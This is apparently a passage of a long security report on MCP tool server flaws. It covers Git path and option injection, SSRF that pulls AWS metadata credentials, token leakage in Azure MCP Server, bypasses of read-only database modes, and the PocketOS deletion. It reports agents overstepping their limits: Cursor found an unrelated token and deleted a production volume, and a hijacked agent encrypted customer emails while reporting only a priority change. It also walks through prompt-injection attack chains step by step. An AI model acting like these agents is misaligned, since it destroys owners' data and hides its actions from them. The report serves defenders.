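The conflict over version numbers makes no practical difference. The CVE records for the ignored limit and the option injection recommend installing 2025.12.17 once it is released, but piwheels lists no release between 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18, so nobody could have installed a version that falls between the two cut-offs. GitHub corrected the number in its own advisory on the ignored limit on 20 December, as the copy in CIRCL's *GHSA-j22h-9j4x-23w5* (2025) shows, but *CVE-2025-68145 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database,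 kept the old one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* puts the cut-off at 8 December, probably a misprint for 18. Anyone updating now should have at least 2026.1.14, because of the flaw in git_add.

### Who is responsible for a bad parameter

Exploiting any of the three flaws requires sending the server a harmful value, which a hijacked agent does in Cyata's scenario. One could therefore argue that the model was at fault and the server only executed the calls it received. The server runs on the owner's machine, under the owner's account, and takes calls from the owner's host. A person with that access could run Git directly and use the same option to overwrite the same file, and nobody considers that a flaw in Git.

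This argument holds only if the caller and the owner are the same person. When an agent makes the call, a stranger may have chosen the parameter by writing a README that the agent read. Baruch Weizman, Cyata's chief technology officer, told SiliconANGLE that assumptions about trust boundaries "collapse once LLMs are placed in the decision loop". The protocol's specification has also always required servers to validate all tool inputs.

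The defects would matter even if nobody hijacked a model. Complaint 604 came from ordinary use of the server. A model that confused two project folders could have committed a change to the wrong one, and the setting that should have prevented this would have had no effect. To tell whether a flaw is in the server, it helps to ask whether the call would be wrong no matter who made it. A tool for viewing differences should never overwrite a file, even at the owner's request, so the flaw in git_diff is in the server. Ignoring a limit that the owner set is also a flaw in the server.

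The test is less conclusive for git_init. An owner could reasonably want to create a repository in a new folder, and the tool did only that. It became dangerous because of what other tools could then do in the folder. Cyata, quoted by TechRadar, called the Git server and the file-writing server together "a toxic combination", although each might look safe alone. MCP doesn't let a server see which other servers the host has connected, so the Git server's developer could not have checked for this combination at run time, but could have restricted where git_init worked. Whoever sets up an agent chooses its tools, and SiliconANGLE relays the advice to evaluate an agent's permissions together rather than tool by tool.

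A hijacked agent can still commit a bad change to the permitted repository, or switch it to an old branch just before someone publishes the site. Because the parameter values are valid, the host and the owner are responsible for such calls.

Fixes to Anthropic's server do not reach copies of it, so whoever maintains a copy has to find and repair the flaws separately. Glama lists a third-party server with the same set of tools as Anthropic's old server, including git_init, which suggests that someone copied the code before September 2025.

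The project leaves it to the person who installs the server to limit which repositories it can use. Without the --repository setting, the server still reads and changes any repository it can reach. The documentation warns about this and advises setting the limit whenever the agent handles content that is not fully trusted. The December path check therefore protects only installations that use the setting. Cyata's statement that the flaws "work on any configuration out of the box" fits git_diff, but a default installation had no path limit to bypass and still has none. Sparesparrow's proposal would have confined the server to approved folders even without the setting. That would have been a safer default, because an agent that reads other people's README files and bug reports is handling untrusted content nearly all the time.

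## Server-side request forgery in document and cloud tools

The flaws in the Git server let a caller name a file or folder outside the permitted one. Many other tools take a network address, and a server that fetches any address it receives can expose far more than its own disk. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker chooses the address and the server sends the request. This works because access on a network often depends on where a request comes from. For example, a company may leave an administration page without a password because only machines inside the company can reach it. If a tool server runs inside the company, an attacker who chooses the address can reach the page through that server.

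In January 2026 the security company BlueRock disclosed a server-side request forgery flaw in Microsoft's tool server for MarkItDown, a program that converts documents into Markdown, a plain text format that language models handle well. BlueRock named the flaw "MCP fURI" (a URI is the general form of a web address), according to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*. The tool can only read, but on some cloud machines it would return credentials that an outsider could use to delete data.

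### From a manuscript to the machine's credentials

MarkItDown's server offers one tool, convert_to_markdown, which takes one parameter. According to the server's documentation, reproduced in Glama's *markitdown-mcp*, that parameter can be any web address, any file path written as a URI, or a URI that contains the data itself.

Suppose the small publisher from the first section moves its agent to a virtual machine rented from AWS and uses MarkItDown to convert the manuscripts and web links that authors send. A stranger submits a manuscript with a planted instruction, and the attack then runs as follows.

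1. The agent converts the manuscript and reads the instruction, which tells it to convert one more source. The address of that source is the machine's metadata service.
2. If the model complies, it makes an ordinary call to convert_to_markdown. The address is a valid URI, so the call matches the tool's schema.
3. The server fetches the address. On AWS the metadata service is at 169.254.169.254, which only has a meaning inside the machine. The stranger could not reach it from home, but the server can.
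4. The service returns the name of the machine's role, which is a set of permissions that AWS lets the machine use without a stored password. A second request, using that name, returns temporary credentials for the role.
5. The server converts the reply to text and passes it back as the tool's result, so the credentials are now in the model's context.

The attacker still has to obtain the login keys. An attacker who exposed keys through the Git server needed a second tool to send them out. MarkItDown's tool can both fetch the keys and send them out, because a request to the attacker's own website can carry text in its address. This requires the model to follow another suspicious instruction, which gives it another chance to refuse, but the agent needs no further permissions. An attacker who can chat with the agent directly could ask it for the result.

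Security Horror's *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026) reports that BlueRock's demonstration returned AWS keys. The weakness was well known before anyone wrote a tool server. The blog calls the 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One the standard example of this kind of theft. An intruder used a misconfigured firewall to get credentials from the metadata service, then copied the records of about 100 million people.

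### How reading leads to deletion

The stolen credentials carry whatever rights the machine's role has, regardless of what MarkItDown itself can do. By default they work from any computer until they expire, usually after a few hours, and the outsider can fetch new ones while the flaw remains open.

Perhaps the publisher's machine also runs the nightly backup and deletes old copies, so someone gave its role full control of the company's cloud storage. With those credentials, the outsider could delete both the manuscripts and the backups. The agent has no deletion tool, and the deletion would not go through the host, so the host could not ask the owner to approve it. The host handled four conversions, including the manuscript itself and the request that sent the credentials out. If it approves read-only tools automatically, it would not have asked the owner about any of them.

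If the machine's role could only read one storage folder, the outsider could copy that folder but not delete anything. The metadata service has no credentials to return if the machine has no role. Whoever configured the machine therefore set the limit on the damage, possibly long before anyone installed an agent on it.

SSRF can also do harm without credentials, because some internal programs carry out an action, such as a restart, when anyone opens a particular address. Developers are not supposed to build programs this way, but they sometimes do when they expect only colleagues to be on the network.

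### What the newer metadata service changes

AWS calls its service the Instance Metadata Service (IMDS). The first version, IMDSv1, answers a plain GET request, the kind a browser sends to open a page. It requires no password or other authentication, so anyone who can choose which address a program on the machine opens can read the service's response.

AWS introduced IMDSv2 in November 2019. Under IMDSv2, a program must first send a PUT request, a type normally used to send data, with a header (a named line of extra information) that specifies how long the session should last. The service returns a session token, which the program must include as a header in every later request. A caller of convert_to_markdown controls the address but not the request type or headers, so the attack fails at the initial PUT request.

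IMDSv2 also does not issue a token if the request carries a header that intermediary servers commonly add. By default, the reply with the token can travel only one network hop, so it does not normally reach a program in a container with its own network.

An attacker can still complete the exchange through a tool that lets the caller set the request type and headers, or by running code on the machine. IMDSv2 also doesn't protect other targets, such as an unprotected administration page elsewhere on the internal network. An AWS machine can accept both versions at once, which lets an attacker use IMDSv1. After updating the machine's software to use IMDSv2, the owner therefore also has to switch IMDSv1 off.

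Petri writes that most AWS machines still rely on IMDSv1, but gives no figure. The number that still accept IMDSv1 would be more useful, since a machine can be exposed through it without ever using it. AWS enables only IMDSv2 by default on newer machine types, but older machines keep their settings until someone changes them.

Google's and Microsoft's metadata services also require a special header. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026), an advisory on a server that fetches web pages, lists virtual machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places where an attacker could steal credentials. Its example is for AWS, and a fetch that cannot add headers should fail against Google's and Microsoft's services.

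### Microsoft's response to BlueRock

Microsoft did not accept that the MarkItDown finding was a significant risk. A spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading, in a statement that Petri reproduces, that a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way "outside its intended design and normal usage patterns".

Microsoft had given a similar answer a little earlier. In *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft*, OX Security says it told Microsoft on 8 December 2025 that any program on the same computer could read private files through the server. The company replied that this was "working as designed", because MarkItDown has only the privileges of the user who starts it and accepts only local connections by default.

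Microsoft's defence against BlueRock's finding is reasonable for a laptop. The documentation says that the server is meant for local use with trusted agents, and a laptop has no cloud metadata service that could expose credentials. The defence is much weaker for an agent on a cloud machine. It also assumes that the user picks the address, but in an indirect prompt injection the attacker picks it. People install a document converter to read documents from others, so an agent that uses one can hardly count as "trusted" in the sense the defence requires. The documentation also warns that the tool can read "any data from the network", so fetching an internal address seems to fall within its design.

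Microsoft's description of the MarkItDown library, as copied in Gitpedia's *Markitdown* in May 2026, advises developers to sanitise untrusted input and to call the narrowest conversion function that will do the job. But OX Security traced the server's only tool to the broad function that accepts any URI. As of 13 May 2026, the newest release listed in piwheels' *markitdown-mcp* was a pre-release from 23 May 2025, so owners had a warning but no update to install for more than three months after BlueRock's disclosure.

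Microsoft recommends running the server in a container when using it with Claude Desktop. The container blocks access to files the owner has not shared with it, but the server still needs a network connection to convert web pages. On an AWS machine that accepts IMDSv1, the server could normally still reach the metadata service.

The problem goes well beyond one product, since BlueRock estimated that 36.7% of the servers it scanned might have the same weakness.

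### Azure MCP Server: a token sent to the wrong address

The attacker gets the MarkItDown server to fetch a secret from inside the network, and could get Azure MCP Server, Microsoft's tool server for its Azure cloud, to send a secret out.

This server can manage much of a company's cloud. Microsoft's *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026) lists 276 tools across 57 Azure services, for tasks that include creating, deploying and monitoring them. The server can use a managed identity, an account that Azure assigns to a program so that nobody has to store a password for it. It proves this identity by attaching a token to its requests, and anyone who holds the token can use the account until the token expires.

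Some of the tools expect the identifier of an Azure resource, such as a particular database. Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) explains that a person who could interact with the agent could submit a web address instead. The server would send a request to that address and might include its token, which an attacker who controlled the address could then read. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting azure.mcp package* (2026) locates the flaw in a function that looks up a resource's availability status, another tool for reading data.

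The server has to confirm that a destination belongs to Azure before it attaches its token to a request. A protection like IMDSv2 would not help here, because the server is entitled to the token and obtains it properly. Blocking internal addresses would not help either, because the attacker's website is public.

Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2026-26118 on 10 March 2026, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and fixes in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17. Snyk lists slightly earlier version numbers, so following Microsoft's is safer. The score is based on a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft says the attacker gains only the permissions of the managed identity, not wider administrator rights, so the score fits a server whose identity has broad permissions. If the identity could only read, the attacker could not delete or stop anything. But an agent that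 deploys services needs permission to change them, which gives companies a reason to grant more than read access. The official record, MITRE's *Azure MCP Server Tools Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), notes no exploitation.

This advisory seems inconsistent with Microsoft's statement on MarkItDown. Here Microsoft treats a person who can talk to the agent as a possible attacker and an unchecked address as a serious defect. By that standard, MarkItDown on a shared cloud machine has a defect too. Microsoft may judge the two differently because it builds Azure MCP Server for remote hosting and documents the MarkItDown server as a local tool. But a developer who finds a converter with an HTTP mode might reasonably put it on a server.

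Version 2.0 of Azure MCP Server, from April 2026, checks destinations more widely. Microsoft's release notes, *New Major Release*, list SSRF protection and address validation across all services, along with confirmation prompts for sensitive and destructive operations. The prompts can stop a hijacked agent from deleting something through the server, but not someone who has already taken the token and can contact Azure directly.

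A list of permitted hosts needs some upkeep. A week after the release, gholliday (2026), in *Kusto*, proposed an addition to the list for Azure Data Explorer, a data analysis service, because the server had been refusing legitimate addresses, including those of US government clouds. The people affected could see the error, and someone wrote a correction. By contrast, when a list of forbidden addresses has a gap, the bad request succeeds and nobody sees an error.

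### mcp-atlassian: no agent to hijack

mcp-atlassian is the most popular open-source tool server for Atlassian's issue tracker, Jira, and its shared notebook, Confluence, with more than four million downloads. In February 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported two flaws in it. An attacker could combine them without planting any text for a model to read, so the attack did not need the "model cooperation" that Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* says prompt injection requires.

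The server has an optional HTTP mode for taking calls over the network. In that mode, it accepted connections by default from every network the computer was on, and it required no login. Anyone on the same café Wi-Fi could call its tools as if they were the owner's agent.

Callers could also choose which Atlassian site the server connected to, because the server read the site's address from a header in the incoming request and did not check it (CVE-2026-27826, scored 8.2). An attacker could supply the address of their own machine, and the server would connect to it as if it were the company's Jira or Confluence. This let the attacker make the server send requests from the victim's position in the network. It did not give them the owner's Atlassian password, because the server used a token that the attacker had supplied with the address.

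The other flaw, CVE-2026-27825, scored 9.1. The tool for downloading Confluence attachments wrote files to any path the caller named, without a check like the one the Git server now applies to repositories. An attacker running a fake Confluence site could control both an attachment's contents and its destination, and so overwrite any file the server's account could write to. If they overwrote a file that the computer runs at the next login, their code could then delete anything that account could delete. The upload tool would also send private files to the fake Confluence site.

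According to Pluto Security's summary, an attacker could run code "as root", meaning with full control of the machine. Whether they could depends on how the owner runs the server. Many owners run it as root inside a container, where the attacker would control the container and whatever the owner has connected to it. On a developer's laptop, the code would normally have the developer's own permissions, which is still a serious risk.

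Pluto Security filed its reports on 19 February, and the sole lead maintainer, Hyeonsoo Lee, released the corrected version 0.17.0 five days later, on 24 February. The fix for Anthropic's Git server had taken 177 days. But a ready-made copy on Docker Hub, where many people get software, was four months old and stayed vulnerable until 3 March. Pluto Security had seen no attacks by the time it published.

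Training a model to resist planted instructions would have made no difference in this case because no model was involved. A login requirement would have stopped the stranger in the café, but not a hijacked agent that had logged in properly and then used the download tool to overwrite a file.

### A sound address check

A server that fetches addresses for callers can check them in six steps, each of which relies on the one before.

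1. **Parse the address.** The server uses the same parser that will later make the request, so that the check and the request cannot disagree about which part is the host.
2. **Allow only known schemes and hosts.** The scheme is the first part of an address, such as "https" for a secure web page or "file" for a file on the disk. A tool for web pages can refuse everything except the two web schemes. A tool for one company's services can also refuse every host that does not belong to that company, which is what Azure MCP Server needed.
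3. **Resolve the name.** The server looks up the numerical IP address behind the host's name. Anyone who owns a domain can point a name in it at an internal address, so a harmless-looking name proves nothing.
4. **Test the resulting IP address.** The server accepts it only if it is a public address. If the name leads to several addresses, the server tests each one.
5. **Connect to that same address.** If the server tests one lookup and then lets its network library do another, the owner of the domain can give a public address the first time and an internal one the second. This trick is known as DNS rebinding.
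6. **Repeat for every redirect.** A website can reply that the page has moved, and most network libraries go to the new address automatically. The server has to turn this off and start again at the first step for each new address.

MarkItDown cannot use a list of allowed hosts, because its users want to convert pages from anywhere on the web. Protection for a tool like this depends entirely on steps three to six.

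Developers have often written only part of this check. The developers of markdownify-mcp, a similar converter, blocked private addresses but in effect left out steps three and six. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025) records that attackers could get around the block with host names and chains of redirects.

The new check in mcp-atlassian is much better. It limits the URL schemes, resolves the hostname, accepts only public addresses and inspects redirects. According to Pluto Security's description, however, it does not ensure that the connection goes to the address it tested, which would allow DNS rebinding. Its list of permitted domains is also optional. Without the list, the check still blocks requests to internal addresses, but a caller can name any public website as the Atlassian site. Most companies use only one or two Atlassian sites, so the list is quick to fill in.

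To protect the network, the check also has to run immediately before the connection. FastGPT, a platform for building AI applications, rejected internal addresses when a user previewed or directly ran a tool server, but not when a user saved a server's address for later. PolicyLayer's *FastGPT Stored MCP Tool URL SSRF* explains that a workflow would then load the saved address and connect to it without any check. Checking an address when someone enters it is still useful for showing them an error.

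### Why auth-fetch-mcp's list missed an address

Step four is to check whether an address is public. Many developers instead compare its text against a list of forbidden addresses. The server auth-fetch-mcp, which lets an assistant read web pages that require a login, checked addresses this way.

Up to version 3.0.0, two tools in auth-fetch-mcp accepted any address, according to CraftedSignal's *auth-fetch-mcp SSRF and Disk Exfiltration Vulnerability* (2026). One opened the page in an automated browser and returned its contents, and the other saved what it fetched in a folder of the caller's choice. Version 3.0.1 added a function to refuse private addresses and loopback addresses, which a computer uses to contact itself. By 1 July 2026, six weeks after the first advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) reported a way to bypass this function.

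The trouble comes from having two address systems. An address in the older system, IPv4, is a number that people usually write as four decimal numbers separated by dots. IPv6 addresses are much longer, and a range of them is reserved for representing IPv4 addresses. Within that range, the IPv4 address can appear in its dotted form or in hexadecimal, where 255 is ff. The original IPv4 address and both IPv6 spellings lead to the same computer.

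The developer of auth-fetch-mcp had tried to catch IPv4 addresses embedded in IPv6 addresses. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* explains that the tool's checking function removed the IPv6 prefix and tested whether the rest was an IPv4 address in dotted form. But the parser always converted that part to hexadecimal before the function received it, so the function did not recognise the IPv4 address and let the request through.

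Adding the hexadecimal form to the list would close this gap, but the method would be as fragile as before. GCVE's *GHSA-v228-72c7-fx8j* records another tool server that missed several IPv6 spellings and also names that resolve to private addresses. It is more reliable to convert every address to its number, reduce an embedded IPv4 address to plain IPv4, and then check which range the number is in, much as the Git server resolves a path before comparing folders. Most programming languages have libraries for this, and a developer who uses one does not have to think of every spelling.

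### Why outbound network rules are still needed

Even a correct check protects only the server that contains it. An owner may run a dozen servers by different developers, and one of them may have an undiscovered flaw. Outbound network rules restrict which destinations a program can contact. The operating system or the network enforces these rules when the connection is made. The address has been converted to a number by then, so it no longer matters how it was spelled.

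Rules on outgoing connections are particularly useful for auth-fetch-mcp, because its browser follows redirects, looks up names and loads whatever else the page refers to on its own. The rules cover every request, including those missed by a function that only inspects the first address before the browser opens it.

To stop requests to the metadata service, an owner has to block its address on the machine itself or turn the service off. CraftedSignal recommends blocking the address at the network perimeter, the boundary between a company's network and the internet, but these requests never reach the perimeter. AWS's security groups, the usual firewall for its virtual machines, do not filter them either.

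MarkItDown needs no cloud credentials, so it can work without access to the metadata service. Azure MCP Server, however, gets its token from that service when it runs on a virtual machine with a managed identity. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26118* suggests an alert for any request from the server's machine to the metadata service, but on such a machine normal use would trigger the alert. It also advises restricting where the machine can send traffic and giving the identity as few permissions as possible, which suits this setup better. If the machine can reach only Azure's own services, a token cannot go to an outside website even when the server attaches it to the wrong request.

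The publisher could protect the role's credentials from a planted instruction with rules that block the metadata service and the office network. The agent could still send the text of an unpublished manuscript to a stranger's website, because a tool that converts pages from anywhere on the web must be able to contact any public address.

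## Database agents: planted orders, broken read-only modes and the PocketOS deletion

Blocking an agent's network connections offers little protection when the attacker's target is a database the agent is supposed to use. A support agent has to read whatever customers write in their tickets and usually needs the company's records to answer them. Anyone who can file a ticket can therefore send text to an agent that can read, and often change, those records.

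In May 2026, Sean Park, a researcher at the security vendor Trend Micro, proposed the name "return-to-tool" for such attacks in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*. Park defines it as a subclass of indirect prompt injection in which the planted text makes an agent call its authorised tools "against the principal it serves", meaning its owner. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker takes over a program by chaining pieces of code that it already contains. Similarly, an attacker who hijacks an agent needs no software of their own because they use the tools its owner has supplied. Trend Micro's researchers built three small systems to test such attacks.

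### Attacks through tickets and a passport

*Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, from TrendAI (Trend Micro's name for this research), describes an experiment with an agent that read support tickets and answered them in a comments table visible to customers. The same PostgreSQL database held a table of login tokens and API keys, which the agent's account could read but customers could not. The agent reached the database through a tool server that was supposed to be read-only. The attacker planted a ticket, worded like an internal procedure, with instructions to look up the tokens and copy them into a comment. The agent did so in two tool calls, and the attacker could then read the tokens by opening the ticket. The second call wrote to the database and should have failed, but a flaw in the server let it through.

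The flaw may matter less to this theft than TrendAI suggests. The agent's normal job was to post comments, which it could not have done through a truly read-only server. A working support agent would need another way to post them, and if hijacked, it could put the tokens in an ordinary reply. The tokens were exposed because the agent's account could read a table it didn't need for its job. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* advises denying such an agent all access to the tokens table.

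In another experiment, the attack did not depend on a software flaw. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, ran on a schedule to read new support tickets and give each one a priority. Its account could write to the database. A ticket sent through the public support form led it to encrypt every email address in the customer table, using PostgreSQL's own encryption functions and a passphrase the attacker chose. The agent then set the ticket's priority as usual and reported only that. At a real company, customers would have been unable to log in or reset their passwords by email.

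The attack worked with six models and with two other agent programs. The newest of the six, Claude Opus 4.1, dates from August 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. TrendAI went through seven versions of the ticket before one worked reliably, and it does not report how often that version failed.

The agent's job was only to set ticket priorities, but it was also allowed to change the email column. TrendAI therefore treats this as a case that ordinary database permissions cannot stop. However, PostgreSQL can limit an account to changing a single column, and an account limited to the priority column could not have changed the customers' addresses. TrendAI recommends a grant this narrow later in the same article, for agents that only write.

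The remaining experiment imitated a bank's check of new customers' passports. Software converted an uploaded image to text, and an agent copied the details into a SQLite database. The image contained hidden text with instructions for the agent to add details from other customers' passports to the uploader's record. The confirmation page then displayed them to the uploader. TrendAI generated 200 versions of the hidden text and tried them on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. It reports no overall success rate, only that most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked something at least once. That is a much weaker claim than Park's earlier description of an attack "reproduced across 13 frontier models".

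For the passport system, TrendAI recommends row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that limits an account to certain rows of a table, such as those of the customer being served. That would work, but SQLite has no user accounts, so the bank would have to switch to another database program or enforce the limit in the tool server.

All of these are experiments, and evidence of similar thefts in real companies is scarce. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, a post by the PostgreSQL hosting company Supabase, states that no customer's data had been reported to leak through MCP. However, a theft made up entirely of permitted tool calls could easily go unreported, because the audit log would show only permitted actions.

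### A dropped table in Eve Security's demonstration

In August 2026 Eve Security, another security vendor, staged a deletion as a controlled demonstration. In *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026), a developer asks Cursor to carry out a ticket from the issue tracker Linear. Cursor loaded a "skill", a file of reusable instructions, that told it how to handle tickets and also ordered it to drop (permanently delete) a table of insurance claims. Cursor did so and confirmed that the table was gone. The headline calls this a production table, though it was part of the demonstration.

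The order came from the skill, not the ticket, so an attacker would have to get a malicious skill into the developer's tools, which is harder than filing a ticket. But the model has less reason to reject an order from a skill, because developers install skills for agents to follow. The order planted in Amazon Q had the same advantage. Migdal suggests reviewing skills before use, like any other outside software.

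Migdal does not name the model or say how many attempts the demonstration took. The article recommends putting an AI security platform between the agent and its tools to judge whether each operation makes sense. It argues that database permissions are not enough because they don't distinguish between a person, a script and a hijacked agent using the same account. But permissions can block a deletion without making that distinction. In PostgreSQL, only a superuser, the table's owner or the owner of its schema can drop a table, so a company can have one account own the tables and give the agent a different one.

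### How the read-only wrapper failed

A company can try to limit an agent to read-only access through the model's instructions, the tool server or the database account. Instructions are the weakest of these, because the model may follow orders in a planted ticket instead.

The tool server in TrendAI's token experiment was Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, first released in November 2024. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how the server protected the database from changes. It opened a read-only transaction before running a query and cancelled the transaction afterward. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and PostgreSQL blocks all changes to its data until a read-only transaction ends.

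The server did not check whether the query contained more than one statement. PostgreSQL accepted several in one string, so a caller could end the read-only transaction with the first statement, which lifted the restriction, and change or delete anything with the next. Datadog's patch sends the query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement. It also closes the database connection after every call.

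Suppose the small publisher's agent answers questions about book orders through the unpatched server. The publisher can connect the server to the database either with an account that owns all the tables or with one that can only read the orders table. The agent sends four queries.

| Query | Owner account | Read-only account |
|---|---|---|
| Read this week's orders | Runs | Runs |
| Delete the orders table | Refused by the read-only transaction | Refused by the read-only transaction |
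| End the transaction, then delete the orders table | Runs, and the table is gone | Refused by the account's permissions |
| End the transaction, then set a time limit of one millisecond on later queries | Runs | Runs |

With the owner account, the deletion fails when sent alone but succeeds when another statement comes before it. With the read-only account, it fails both times. In the third query, the transaction has already ended, but PostgreSQL still checks whether the account has permission to delete the table.

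The last query works with either account because the time limit is a connection setting, which any account can change. The old server reused connections, so the limit would also apply to the next caller, whose query would fail if it took longer than a millisecond. The limit stays in place until the connection has been idle for ten seconds. No data is lost, but the agent may be unable to answer questions until then. Datadog's patch stops the last two queries because each contains more than one statement. A publisher able to choose would use both the patch and the read-only account.

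### An abandoned server with 100,000 downloads

A researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a report with a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, a software company with its own copy of the server, received the patch on 9 April and released it the same day. Anthropic added a fix to its code on 29 May but archived the project that day as not ready for production use, without releasing the fixed version.

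People kept downloading the flawed software. In August 2025 Datadog counted about 21,000 downloads a week from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and 1,000 a week from Docker Hub. The Docker Hub image eventually passed 100,000 downloads, according to TrendAI, which reported the flaw to Docker on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the report two days later and then removed the image.

The download count includes repeated and automated downloads, so it cannot support Park's inference that the image was running in "countless production deployments". TrendAI also writes that the flaw had been public for more than a year when Docker removed the image, but Datadog had published it only five months before TrendAI's report. The first private report was more than a year old.

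Other servers have had similar problems. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the security tester Maximilian Hildebrand got around the read-only modes of 14 database tool servers in July 2026. In September AWS disclosed a bypass in its PostgreSQL server, which checked each query against a list of forbidden inputs that was incomplete, like auth-fetch-mcp's list of forbidden addresses. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) recommends updating to version 1.1.7 and calls a database account with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit on every query it receives. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, a record for another server whose restrictions failed, also asks users to set fine-grained permissions in the database.

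For read-only use, AWS advises giving the account permission to connect, to use the schemas it needs and to read the tables in them. It also advises making the account's transactions read-only by default. This default helps prevent accidents, but a query can change it, much as the query in the table changed the time limit. Stopping an attacker therefore depends on the account having no write permissions.

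A read-only account can still reveal every table it can read. An account with too many rights may also reveal files on the database server's disk, because PostgreSQL has functions that read them. The news site Forkast reports that callers could use these functions to get around the restricted mode of Postgres MCP Pro, another tool server. PostgreSQL lets superusers read files this way but not ordinary accounts, which is one more reason not to connect an agent as a superuser.

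### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An accident in April 2026 shows the harm a deletion can do to a company better than these experiments do. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent deleted the live production database that customers depend on, although nobody had planted an instruction to do so.

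The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the day after the deletion that the agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The agent searched for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request. The volume held the production database, and according to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

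Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and adds that the token had access to the entire account. Later retellings are less reliable. For example, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent used an AWS key, which contradicts both first-hand accounts.

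The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. A token for the staging environment alone should have kept the agent out of production. But Crane needed to manage domains, presumably those of the live service, and Abdelwahab lists no token that allows changes to domains but not deletions. A narrower token might therefore still have let the agent delete this volume.

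Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules warned the agent against destructive actions. Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The reply is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and has no record of its earlier reasoning beyond the text of the conversation. It does show how narrow a written rule can be, since the rule it quotes forbids destructive Git commands and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", which applies equally to a prompt that tells a database agent only to read.

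### What PocketOS got back

Railway kept PocketOS's regular backups with the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

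Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said that Railway restored the deleted data within thirty minutes of their speaking on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's post announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* states that several months of data could not be fully recovered, but that was true only of the backup Crane had restored himself before Railway's recovery.

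PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days, not just those thirty minutes, and its customers spent a weekend on emergency work. Neither company has explained how they combined the recovered database with the bookings that people had entered or reconstructed in the meantime.

Railway does not say outright which copy it used. Abdelwahab describes "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site for every customer, in case of a fire or hardware failure. He also says the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests some of them may also have survived. Either way, a recent copy existed, but PocketOS could not see it and had to rely on Railway to restore it.

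The deletion would have been easier to reverse if the agent had used Railway's web dashboard, which waited 48 hours before deleting a volume and let the customer cancel during that time. The agent instead used the API, which deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

### Counting accidents

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a collection of AI incidents by the data security vendor Cyera, opens with the PocketOS case. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved. According to the article, 65 of the 188, about a third, involved deleted data or destroyed code, and in almost all of those 65 a coding agent ran without a confirmation step for destructive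 commands.

These figures are rough. The article's three main categories add up to 218 incidents instead of 188, perhaps because some incidents count twice, and its chart shows 69 deletions but its text gives 65. The researchers sorted the reports with Claude Opus 4.7 before reviewing them by hand. They acknowledge that their sources favour dramatic, public incidents, so less visible failures are almost certainly missing. The collection also can't show how likely an agent is to delete something, because nobody knows how many agents worked without incident.

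Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies letting agents act unattended. That is plausible, but by then more people were also using coding agents, and journalists had become more interested in the agents' mistakes.

Adversa AI, another vendor, counted only cases in which a coding agent had destroyed data and found nine well-documented ones in fourteen months. In about half of them, the user had turned off the safety settings. The task was usually sensible, such as clearing a cache. The damage came from details like how the command line interpreted a file name, so better judgement about what to delete would not have prevented those losses.

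### What makes a deletion recoverable

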